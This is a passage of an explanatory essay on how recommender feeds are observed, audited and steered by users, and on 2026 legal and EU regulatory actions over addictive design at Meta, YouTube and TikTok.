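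The random assignment remains sound. Guess and colleagues measured what happened when people switched from Facebook's autumn 2020 feed to a chronological one. They cannot establish what the ordinary feed does in a quieter year, because Facebook was not running its ordinary feed for most of the study. This also limits the finding on polarisation. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild alternative. A comparison with the normal ranking might have found a larger difference, though nobody has shown this.

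If a tenant measures a flat's temperature for a week to check whether the heating is adequate, and the landlord turns up the boiler on the third day, the readings are accurate but describe a setting that the tenant did not know about and may never get again. The landlord may have had a good reason, such as a cold snap, and fear of violence after the election is enough to explain Meta's changes. There is no evidence that Meta made them to influence the study. But Bagchi and colleagues are right that a company could do this on purpose, and that outsiders would find it hard to tell. The academics had registered their methods in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the system they were studying.

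### The platform watches users, and others watch the platform

The platform can record every post it showed a user, how long they looked at it, what they did next and which version of the ranking they had. It has to infer users' beliefs and feelings from their behaviour.

These inferences can be stable but wrong. Meta's software placed up to 95 per cent of adult US users on a scale from liberal to conservative, using their demographics, language, location and the Pages they engaged with. The scores were very stable from week to week. But when González-Bailón and colleagues compared them with survey answers, only 59 per cent of the people whom Meta labelled conservative described themselves that way, and the software correctly identified just 30 per cent of self-described moderates.

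Researchers outside the platform can ask people what they think, which the platform seldom does, and can collect public posts and records of what volunteers see on their screens. They usually cannot see what everyone else saw, which ranking algorithm was running, or which posts it left out. A regulator or a congressional committee can demand such records, but the public may not learn what they contain.

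For this second observer, the platform's settings are part of the hidden state. Views of false stories may fall because there are fewer false stories or because the platform demotes them more strongly. The observer cannot tell which from view counts alone, just as one cannot tell interest from habit by clicks alone. Outsiders can get further measurements in several ways.

| Method | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
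|---|---|---|
| Published code | Which reactions the ranking combines, and by what rules | What the trained model has learned, and whether the published version is the one in use |
| Tests run by the platform | What a different ranking does to comparable users | Changes the platform makes during the test, and how creators would respond if everyone got the new ranking |
| Donated data | What particular people saw and did | What non-donors saw, and anything missing from the platform's export |
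| Automated test accounts | How the recommender responds to a chosen pattern of viewing | What real people see, and how it affects them |

Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from the code X released in 2026 because it omits the model's weights. Donated data come from users who request their own records under European privacy law and pass them to researchers. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, reports that TikTok's exports list links and times but don't include the videos, so the evidence is lost when the links expire. A browser extension, like the one that re-ranked feeds on X, can record what appears on the screen.

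Automated accounts are run by software that imitates a user, for example by watching every cookery video to the end. Researchers control exactly what the account does, so they can attribute a change in its recommendations to its behaviour more confidently than they could with a real person's account. But small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can lead two teams to different conclusions about the same platform.

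Of these methods, only a test with surveys directly measures effects on people. A log can show that a teenager saw a series of videos about body image, but not how the videos affected them. Stravato Emes therefore argues for evidence that users help to produce. This seems right for questions about harm, but such evidence still needs a comparison group to separate the recommender's influence from other influences on the user.

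### Access under European law

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that there were about 25 of them by September 2026. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal summary, notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox that August. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, undergo independent audits and explain their algorithms to regulators. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

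Article 40 of the act gives researchers a right to data if they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and are studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or minors. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that where they apply depends on the data they want. Since 2023, they have been able to apply to the company itself for data that is already public on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts, and since October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator.

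Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so most applications for internal data go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers elsewhere can apply to their own country's regulator, which makes a first assessment and forwards the file. The Irish regulator then decides whether the applicants qualify and sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, and the two sides can go to mediation. The regulator can end the access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

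The process has started slowly. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, was written after the regulator published guidance in February 2026. It states that the regulator had not yet sent any platform a request and had reportedly rejected one application. Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*, announced that Slovenia's regulator would hold a briefing on 2 December 2026 to introduce researchers to the data access rules.

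In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests, and the access it offered matched a subscription that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. It had also turned down researchers who could not prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. *Digital Services Act*, a German commentary from the outlet Netzpolitik, reports that the Commission rejected this demand for proof. The Commission also decided that taking more than two months over a request is an unlawful delay, and that qualified researchers may collect public data automatically without asking the platform first.

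Researchers have also gone to court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free and unlimited access to X's public data until 30 June for research on the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), writing from the claimants' side in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, say the ruling lets researchers sue in the country where they work. An earlier case had failed because the organisation waited too long to bring it. The right to data is of limited use to a small research group if it has to sue before each election.

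Even full compliance would leave gaps. Stravato Emes cites studies which found that the platforms' official research tools omit about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. The act also never defines "data". According to a summary of Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, platforms use this to offer only aggregated datasets they compiled themselves. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not require platforms to run experiments, so a European researcher who wanted to repeat the 2020 test would still need the company to agree, or would have to work from the user's browser.

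Platforms can object that a request would endanger the security of their service or reveal confidential information, especially trade secrets. They also have duties under privacy law. These concerns have merit, since records of what people read can reveal their politics or health, and spammers could exploit the exact rules for demotion. Meta withheld the network of friendships from the 2020 researchers for privacy reasons, but this stopped them from locating the small minority of users who spread most of the false stories.

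But neither objection applies to everything the academics lacked. A list of ranking changes with their dates contains no personal data. It probably has little commercial value four years after an election, and Meta had already given it to a congressional committee.

### What an operator would have to disclose

To check the claim that Facebook's ranking cuts untrustworthy content by 41 per cent, outsiders would need a dated record of every substantial change to the ranking, including temporary ones, and of the groups of users affected. They would also need the weekly amounts of untrustworthy content in both feeds. Because the researchers assigned people to the feeds at random, the gap between the feeds in any week reflects the ranking running that week. Comparing the gap before and after each change would indicate how much the emergency measures contributed, although changes in the news could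 also affect it.

The company would have to disclose its definitions and their error rates too. González-Bailón and colleagues could publish the error rates of Meta's political labels because the project had surveyed people, and readers can use those rates to judge how far to trust any result that uses the labels. If the company quotes its own tests, it would also have to release those with unwelcome results.

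Meta was right not to keep its ranking fixed during the 2020 studies, since doing so would have exposed people to more false claims about the election for the sake of an experiment. Requiring a platform to keep a record of changes is much less demanding. If publishing the record immediately would help people evade the rules, the company could give it to a regulator, or to an observer such as Wagner, and publish it once the measures have ended.

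The same problem has already come up under the new European law. According to Stravato Emes, the auditors who examined TikTok's compliance could not verify whether the company had changed its system during the period they were assessing. An auditor who doesn't know which version of the system was running cannot hold the operator to account and has to take its word for what happened, as the academics did in 2020.

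## How far users can steer a recommender

Ordinary users know even less than an auditor about which version of a ranking is running. But they can influence the ranking in a way an auditor cannot, because the software learns from what they do. Rakova and Chowdhury showed that the standard diagram of supervisory control still works with the user as supervisor. Whether real users can supervise a recommender depends partly on how a platform responds when they tell it to stop recommending something.

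### Buttons for rejecting a video

YouTube users can dislike a video, mark it "Not interested", remove it from their watch history or choose "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, tested all four controls in *Does this button work?* (2022). For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension and, according to Mozilla, donated records of about 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022.

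The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video, and Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its four feedback signals. In a placebo group, pressing it sent nothing, and the last group had no button. The placebo group rejected videos too, so its later recommendations showed what YouTube would have recommended without a signal. A recommendation counted as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had rejected, as judged by research assistants and a machine-learning model.

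| Signal sent to YouTube | Rate of bad recommendations | Reduction against the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The rates in the middle column come from the trade publication Tubefilter (2022) and the reductions come from Mozilla, so rounding explains the small mismatches between them. The rates cover pairs of videos that Mozilla classed as high-risk, so 39 per cent is not the share of bad recommendations in a whole feed.

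In its summary, Mozilla calls the effect of the controls negligible. That is about right for "Dislike" and "Not interested", but too harsh for a signal that prevented more than two-fifths of the bad recommendations. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to part of the test, since someone who blocks one channel has not asked YouTube to remove similar ones, but it doesn't explain why "Not interested" did so little.

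User controls worked better in a newer test of TikTok. TikTok lets people refresh their feed, filter out keywords and mark videos "Not Interested", though its own documentation advises them to "simply use and enjoy the app". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the others. Betting videos made up 44.5 per cent of the feed for an account that watched them and 1.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything.

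The researchers then cloned these accounts by sending TikTok the same viewing history under new names. In one trial, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos for clones that kept watching them, 16 per cent for clones that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for clones that pressed "Not Interested" on each one. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. The button worked even though the clones using it watched each cooking video before rejecting it. In 15 longer runs across the three topics, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

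The difference from YouTube may be due to the platform or to the four years between the tests, but the accounts also behaved differently. Kaplan and colleagues' software rejected every cooking video it recognised. To do the same, a person would have to use a button that TikTok keeps in the Share menu or behind a long press on the screen, where many users may never find it.

The improvement was also easy to undo. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting their topic and went back to watching it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than a twin that kept rejecting them. Accounts that had rejected videos only by skipping them relapsed in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Relapses were less common among accounts that had used "Not Interested".

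When a feed returns to a topic the user has rejected, that may not be a fault, since someone who watches every cooking video seems to want more of them. But someone trying to give up gambling may watch gambling videos out of the habit they wanted to break. TikTok's software has to weigh a recent view against 200 earlier rejections, and users have no setting to adjust that weighting.

Steering towards a topic appears easier. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built software that learns which interactions, such as likes, drive TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic and mood. In control-theory terms, the software is the controller and the recommender is the plant.

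### The effort of leaving a category

People change careers, get divorced or lose interest in violent films, but their old clicks stay in the record. Rakova and Chowdhury propose measuring the "barrier to exit", the effort a user must make before a recommender registers that the user's preferences have changed.

They calculate a stand-in for this effort from ratings on the film site MovieLens. For each period, they multiply the user's rating of each film by the film's relevance to a category and add the results. If someone gives 4 stars to a film with a violence relevance of 0.9 and 2 stars to one with 0.5, their violence score is 3.6 + 1 = 4.6. They then set thresholds two standard deviations above and below the recent average score, and average these thresholds across categories. The barrier is the sum of a category's scores from a period when its score is above the upper threshold to a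 period when it is below the lower one.

With the thresholds still at 10 and 2, a user whose scores for violence run 11, 8, 6, 3, 1 has a barrier of 29. A user who leaves faster, with scores of 11, 5, 1, has a barrier of 17.

The barrier is a poor measure of how much the recommender contributes to the delay. The public MovieLens data don't include the recommendations, so a barrier of 29 could mean that the software kept recommending violent films or that the person lost interest in them slowly. The barrier also rises if a person rates more films. Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge that a full analysis would require playing out the same person's history in counterfactual worlds. Kaplan and colleagues' clones come close to this for software, because they share a past and differ only in what they do next.

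Rakova and Chowdhury's proposed use of the measure is more promising than the formula. A platform could show users their own barrier for each category, warn them when it gets high and let them adjust the thresholds. Users would then have a display as well as controls, as supervisors of industrial systems expect to have.

### Listening with the algorithm in mind

Many people steer a recommender without using any special button, for example by avoiding a video they would enjoy because they don't want ten more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call such users strategic in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. A strategic user tries to get the most satisfaction over a whole series of recommendations, while a naive user reacts to each item in whatever way is most satisfying at that moment.

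Suppose a user gets a value of 1 from watching a cat video, but watching it makes the platform fill the next ten places with cat videos worth 0.2 each. If the user skips it, the next ten videos are a mixture worth 0.5 each. Watching gives 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 and skipping gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, so a strategic user skips a video they like, and the platform records a lack of interest.

To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom 657 remained in the final sample. They told half of the participants that the player would learn their taste and recommend music at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Everyone listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, a third of the participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to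 likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest read neither. The player in fact chose every song at random, so differences between the groups could not come from different recommendations.

People who had read about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for people who had read about listening time. The listening-time group also used the buttons on about three fewer songs than people who had read nothing, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. They seem to have concluded that likes no longer mattered much. They also appeared to vary their listening time more from song to song, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

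The promise of recommendations by itself led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3 more within the first five seconds and spend less time on each song. Cen and colleagues interpret this as people training the algorithm at the expense of enjoying the music.

One result fits Cen and colleagues' account less well. If people adapt to an algorithm in order to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. Participants may have acted out of habit from real music services or tried to help the researchers. Cen and colleagues argue that helpfulness can't be the main explanation, because promising participants personal recommendations also increased clicks on controls, such as pause, that no instruction mentioned. But such a promise might simply make people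 pay more attention to the player.

The participants' own reports support the view that they acted strategically. Nearly half said they do so on real platforms. Some use a private browser window or keep separate accounts for different moods, and some ignore songs they like. The experiment doesn't show whether any of these tactics improve their recommendations.

### Clicking less to limit influence

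Users may want to protect their opinions as well as improve their feeds. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adapts control theorists' weighted-average opinion model so that users can choose whether to click. If they don't click, the recommendation drops out of the average and their opinion drifts back towards where it began.

In the main simulation, a user's opinion starts at −1 and the platform always recommends +1. Each new opinion is a weighted sum of the initial opinion (0.25), the current opinion (0.2) and the recommendation (0.55). If the user always clicks, their opinion settles where *x* = 0.25 × (−1) + 0.2*x* + 0.55, which gives *x* = 0.375, so the recommendations have moved them past neutral.

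Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare this passive user with two reactive ones. The first halves their clicks with each block of eight recommendations until they stop clicking, and their opinion returns to −1. The second checks their opinion at the end of each block and, if it has moved by 0.1 or more, makes three fewer clicks in the next. With the weights above, this user drops from eight clicks per block to five, then to two, and stays there.

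Users in the model value clicking and dislike ending up far from their initial opinion. If the two count equally and every click is worth 1, the passive user's long-run score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.375 = −0.19. The user who quits scores 0, and the one who settles at two clicks in eight scores about 0.12. The main result is that users can keep their opinion within a chosen distance of its starting point by clicking selectively, without quitting the platform. However, a user who cares little about drift may do as well or better by always clicking.

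However, the check at the end of each block misses a large swing in opinion within the block. During the two clicks, this user's opinion jumps from −0.99 to about 0.32, then falls back over the next six steps. Few people change their minds like that. The model also assumes this recovery, and the experiment on X suggests that the assumption may be wrong, since people who turned the ranked feed off did not return to the views of those who had never used it. A real user would also have to notice their own drift. Someone whom a feed has gradually persuaded may regard the new opinion as their own, perhaps rightly.

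### Fans who rearrange their playlists

One person's clicks have little effect on what a recommender shows other people. Groups can do more, because the platform trains its model on everyone's data. Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues set out a theory of this in 2023, called algorithmic collective action. In the theory, a fraction of a platform's users agree to change the data they control, and the platform trains on the mixture of changed and unchanged data. For example, these users might all add the same signal to their data and always pair it with the same label, so that the trained model associates the two.

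*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applies the theory to fans who want a music service to recommend a new song. Each fan adds the song once to a playlist they own and changes nothing else. The recommender takes the start of a playlist and predicts which songs should follow, so the fans' only real decision is where to put the song.

In the strategy for small groups, the fans estimate how often each song appears across the whole service. Each fan then inserts the new song directly after the rarest song in their playlist. If that rare song is in only three playlists, the new song follows it in one case out of three, which is a strong pattern for the model to learn. If the fan instead inserted the new song after a hit that appears in 30,000 playlists, it would follow the hit in only one case out of 30,000.

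Larger groups can do better by placing the new song before popular ones. The fans count the songs in their pooled playlists, find the most frequent one and insert the new song directly before it wherever it occurs. They repeat this with the remaining playlists until they have used them all. This concentrates their effort on similar stretches of music, which helps because a recommender that shows ten songs gives the eleventh no exposure.

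Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested both strategies on a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for its customers, trained on Spotify playlists. They measured success by amplification, which is the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans changed. An amplification of 1 means the song gets exposure in proportion to the fans' numbers.

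With 0.025 per cent of the playlists, the rare-song strategy reached an amplification of up to 25, about 40 times that of an average song with the same number of appearances. At that maximum, the song was recommended for about 0.6 per cent of playlists. With 2 per cent of the playlists, the popular-song strategy reached an amplification of about 10, so the song was recommended for one playlist in five. With 0.02 per cent, inserting the song at random places had no effect.

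The fans need little information and don't have to know the model's weights. A group with 1 per cent of the playlists got more than 85 per cent of the full effect by estimating how rare songs were from Spotify's public play counts. Other users lost little, since the new song seldom displaced one they would have wanted, and the losses were not concentrated on any particular artist.

But this was a test on stored data, in which only one group acted and nobody responded. On a live service, Deezer's engineers could discount the insertions, and fans of other artists could copy the method and compete for the same places. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also warn that a star's fans, or one person with many playlists, could use the method to take exposure from the newcomers it was meant to help.

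### Observers inside the system

In the 1970s, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems. In the first, an engineer stands outside a machine and describes it, as with a thermostat and a room. In the second, also called second-order cybernetics, the observer is part of the system, and an explanation of the system must include the act of observing and describing it.

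A recommender and its users fit this second description. The platform's model of its users treats a like as a sign of enjoyment, while users may model the platform as taking a like as an instruction to send more. Each acts on its model, which changes the behaviour the other is trying to predict. Neither is a passive plant like the heated room, which has no model of its thermostat. Participants in Cen and colleagues' study changed their behaviour after reading one short description of an algorithm, even though the songs were still chosen at random.

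This makes the observability problem harder. Engineers already had to separate interest from habit as causes of a click. The user's belief about the algorithm is a third cause, and a news story or rumour can change it overnight. A log collected while people thought that likes mattered may mislead a company that retrains on it after they stop believing that. Publishing the ranking weights would help outsiders check the system, but users would also change their behaviour, and so the data, much as publishers changed their posts once they learned what Facebook rewarded.

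Second-order cybernetics explains why a platform cannot treat its users as mere objects of control, but it can make users sound like joint operators, which they are not. A platform tests its model of users on millions of people, while most users have only their own feeds to learn from. Many of the people Mozilla surveyed described trial and error, and one complained that blocked sources "eventually return".

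### Users' share of responsibility

Users influence what recommenders do, which may suggest that they share responsibility for it. Their reactions train the model, including the part that selects videos for strangers. Many users also shape their feeds deliberately, and some of the controls work. A person who watches every dangerous stunt to the end has, at least causally, helped promote stunts.

Moral responsibility also requires that a person could have foreseen the outcome and chosen otherwise. Judged by the same standards as the lift operator, a typical user has time to press a button but meets few of the other conditions for responsibility. They see their own feed but not the feeds their clicks affect. They may not know that "Don't recommend channel" does far more than "Dislike", or that TikTok has a "Not Interested" button at all. The influence of one person's viewing on a stranger's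 feed is tiny and practically impossible to trace. This second argument is the better one for most of a recommender's effects on other people.

By contrast, organised fans who agree on a song and a method know what they want and can roughly predict the result, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the songs they displace. The same would apply, with more at stake, to a campaign that used the method to spread a false cancer cure. The organisers would deserve more blame than a member who added one item to a playlist without knowing how the scheme worked.

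Users also have some responsibility for their own feeds, and the platform's design affects how much. Someone who knows about an effective button and never uses it has less reason to complain than someone who couldn't find it. Mozilla asked YouTube to explain inside the app what each control does, for example that blocking a channel may leave similar channels in the feed. Companies have a reason to welcome such a notice, because it would give users more responsibility as well as more control.

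The companies can reply that users often don't know what is good for them, or that their stated wishes conflict with their behaviour. YouTube's concern about echo chambers is one such argument. These arguments may justify ignoring a request, but a company that overrides a user's choice for the user's own good cannot then say that the user chose the result. If a user rejects betting videos for a month and then watches three on a bad evening, the user is responsible for watching them, but the company is responsible for how many more its software recommends the next day.

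Users can also leave. Staying suggests that a person accepts the feed if they could get the same videos elsewhere, but it suggests this much less for a musician whose audience is on one service or a teenager whose friends all use the same app. Clicking less, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, reduces the recommender's influence without changing what it offers. Choosing among several rankings would give users more control, but only if they can find out how the rankings differ. YouTube could run Mozilla's placebo test on far more people than Mozilla could recruit, and show the result beside each button.

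## Addictive design before juries and regulators

A company accused of building a compulsive product can point out in its defence that someone who watches videos until two in the morning could have stopped after any of them. TikTok comes close to saying this in its 2025 risk report. As Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company writes there that some risks to adults arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform".

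In 2026, two American juries and the European Commission each decided against a platform whose users had kept scrolling. They gave different weight to the user's own conduct because they were answering different questions.

| | *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube* | New Mexico's consumer case against Meta | The EU's preliminary finding against TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did careless design or a missing warning harm this person? | Did Meta mislead the public about safety? | Did TikTok properly assess and reduce the risks to its users? |
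| What counts as the system | One user and two apps, leaving out the content | Meta's public statements and the facts behind them | The whole app, its recommender and its users in the EU |
| What the company had to know | That such harm was reasonably foreseeable | That its statements were misleading | Whatever a diligent assessment would have found |
| The user's scrolling | Can affect causation and the division of fault | Largely irrelevant | Part of the risk that TikTok must assess |

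### Suing over design instead of content

American platforms have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. If a girl develops an eating disorder after an app shows her videos about starving, a lawsuit over the videos will normally fail because it treats the app as their publisher. This is true even if the company knew about the videos, whereas the EU's hosting exemption ends once a service knows that content is illegal.

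Lawyers for injured users therefore sue over the product. A federal appeals court allowed such a claim to proceed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. Parents of two of them argued that the filter encouraged speeding. Snap designed the filter, so the claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

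A feed is harder to separate from its content. An endless feed shows nothing without videos, so a company can argue that the videos keep people there. But suppose two apps carry the same videos, and one stops after ten to ask whether the user wants more, while the other keeps playing. If children stay up an hour later with the second app, the videos cannot explain the difference. This comparison can support a claim about autoplay or endless scrolling. It works less well for a claim about ranking, because a different ranking shows people different videos.

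### One user and two apps

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman whose lawyers called her Kaley at trial, began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said the apps had contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. She sued in 2023. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and the jurors were told to disregard the content she saw.

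The jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent in designing and running their platforms, and whether they failed to warn users of dangers they knew about. Kaley also had to show that this conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

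The test mattered because much of the defence consisted of other explanations. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. This answer is weaker than it seems, because an unhappy home and a compulsive app can both contribute, and a child with troubles at home may be more vulnerable to the app. YouTube argued that it resembled television, that her use had declined as she got older, and that she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. That is very little exposure to endless scrolling, but Shorts only began in 2020, and the figure doesn't cover autoplay on the ordinary videos she had watched since she was six.

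On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of the jurors found both companies liable on both claims. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, the latter because the jury also found "malice, oppression or fraud". The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. If the companies split the compensatory damages in the same proportion as the punitive damages, Meta owes $4.2 million in total and YouTube $1.8 million.

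The jury assigned no responsibility to Kaley or her parents. In California, a claimant's own carelessness can reduce compensation, so if the jury had held Kaley 20 per cent responsible, her $3 million would have fallen to $2.4 million. Her age may explain why it didn't, because the law expects a child to take only as much care as other children of that age. A man who downloaded Instagram at 35 and stayed up at night scrolling would have a harder case, even if the design affected him in the same way.

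On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies' request for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". She held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices. Meta appealed in July, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Google has said it will too. The verdict does not require either company to change its app.

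### Misleading a whole state

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and ordered it to pay the state $375 million, more than 60 times what Kaley won. Meta violated the act by misleading the public about the risks to young users' mental health and the risk of sexual exploitation, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026), a report from the local radio station KANW.

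The act covers false or misleading statements that a business knowingly makes in the course of trade and that may deceive someone, even if nobody is deceived. The state therefore did not need an injured plaintiff like Kaley, or proof that Instagram rather than a difficult home had made her ill. Suppose a company tells parents that its app doesn't affect sleep, although its own research has found that the app keeps many teenagers awake. The statement is misleading even if nobody can identify which teenagers lost sleep because of the app. The penalty depends on the number of violations rather than how badly one person was hurt. The act allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so a $375 million penalty implies at least 75,000 violations.

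In a consumer-protection case over misleading statements, the argument that users kept scrolling has little force, because the misleading statement is itself the violation. Users also cannot knowingly accept a risk that the company has hidden from them. But such a case does little to change the feed, because the company could comply by describing an addictive product honestly and leaving it as it is.

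New Mexico tried to change Meta's platforms in a second phase of the case, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, a claim governments have traditionally brought against people who block roads or pollute rivers. On 6 August, Biedscheid agreed and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes his comparison of the platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls. He wrote that the harm to children becomes a burden on families, schools, hospitals and the police.

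The comparison with a factory extends the system boundary well beyond the app. It also partly answers the argument about the user's choice, because a school that has to support a depressed pupil did not choose to use Instagram. The comparison fits the pupils less well, since they open the app themselves, while people who live near a factory don't choose to run it. Meta objected that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air or water, and that young people in the state also use other platforms. Their use of other platforms makes it hard to tell how much of the burden is due to Meta.

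Biedscheid limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day, and ordered Meta to pause their notifications at night and during school hours. But he did not order changes to the ranking, endless scrolling or autoplay. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* notes that the state had asked for changes to the algorithms because they create harmful feedback loops. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

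He therefore declined to order changes to two of the features for which the jury in Los Angeles had awarded damages. The Los Angeles case concerned compensation for past harm and this one an order about future design, but it is hard to see why Section 230 should treat autoplay as the company's own conduct in one state and not in the other. The time limit also leaves the loop intact, because for three hours a day the software can keep learning what keeps a teenager watching.

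The order applies only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures, according to Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal the jury's verdict and Biedscheid's ruling.

### The duty to assess risk in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act applies whether or not anyone has been injured or a platform has made a misleading statement. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to diligently identify, analyse and assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders influences them. Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they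 identify.

Article 34 covers risks from how people use a service as well as from its design, so a platform that blames its users' habits must still assess the risks those habits create. It cannot plead ignorance either, because failing to assess the risks is itself a breach. What the company knew does affect the penalty, since the Commission can fine it only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

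The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and issued a preliminary finding on 6 February 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode", and that research shows this may lead to compulsive behaviour.

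The Commission believed TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These signs are useful because a platform that relies on clicks may be unable to tell interest from habit. A teenager who watches football for an hour after school may have the same total viewing time as one who opens the app 40 times between midnight and 4 a.m., but TikTok already has the records that distinguish them.

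The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. It suggested disabling endless scrolling over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", and that its parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. On that revenue, the maximum fine of 6 per cent would be about $11 billion.

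### Viewing time and explicit choices

A second preliminary finding, on 6 November, dealt directly with the feedback loop known as a "rabbit hole", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission objected that the software gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, from the Society for Computers & Law, summarises the Commission's suggested remedies, which include relying more on explicit preferences, disabling viewing time as a signal and testing the algorithm regularly.

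This in effect answers the defence that the user kept scrolling. The Commission treats pressing "Not interested" as the user's decision, but continued watching as partly a product of the design. The distinction makes sense for someone trying to stop watching videos about dieting. It is less convincing for the many people who never press a button and are content for the app to learn from what they watch. Their feeds might get noticeably worse if the app stopped using viewing time.

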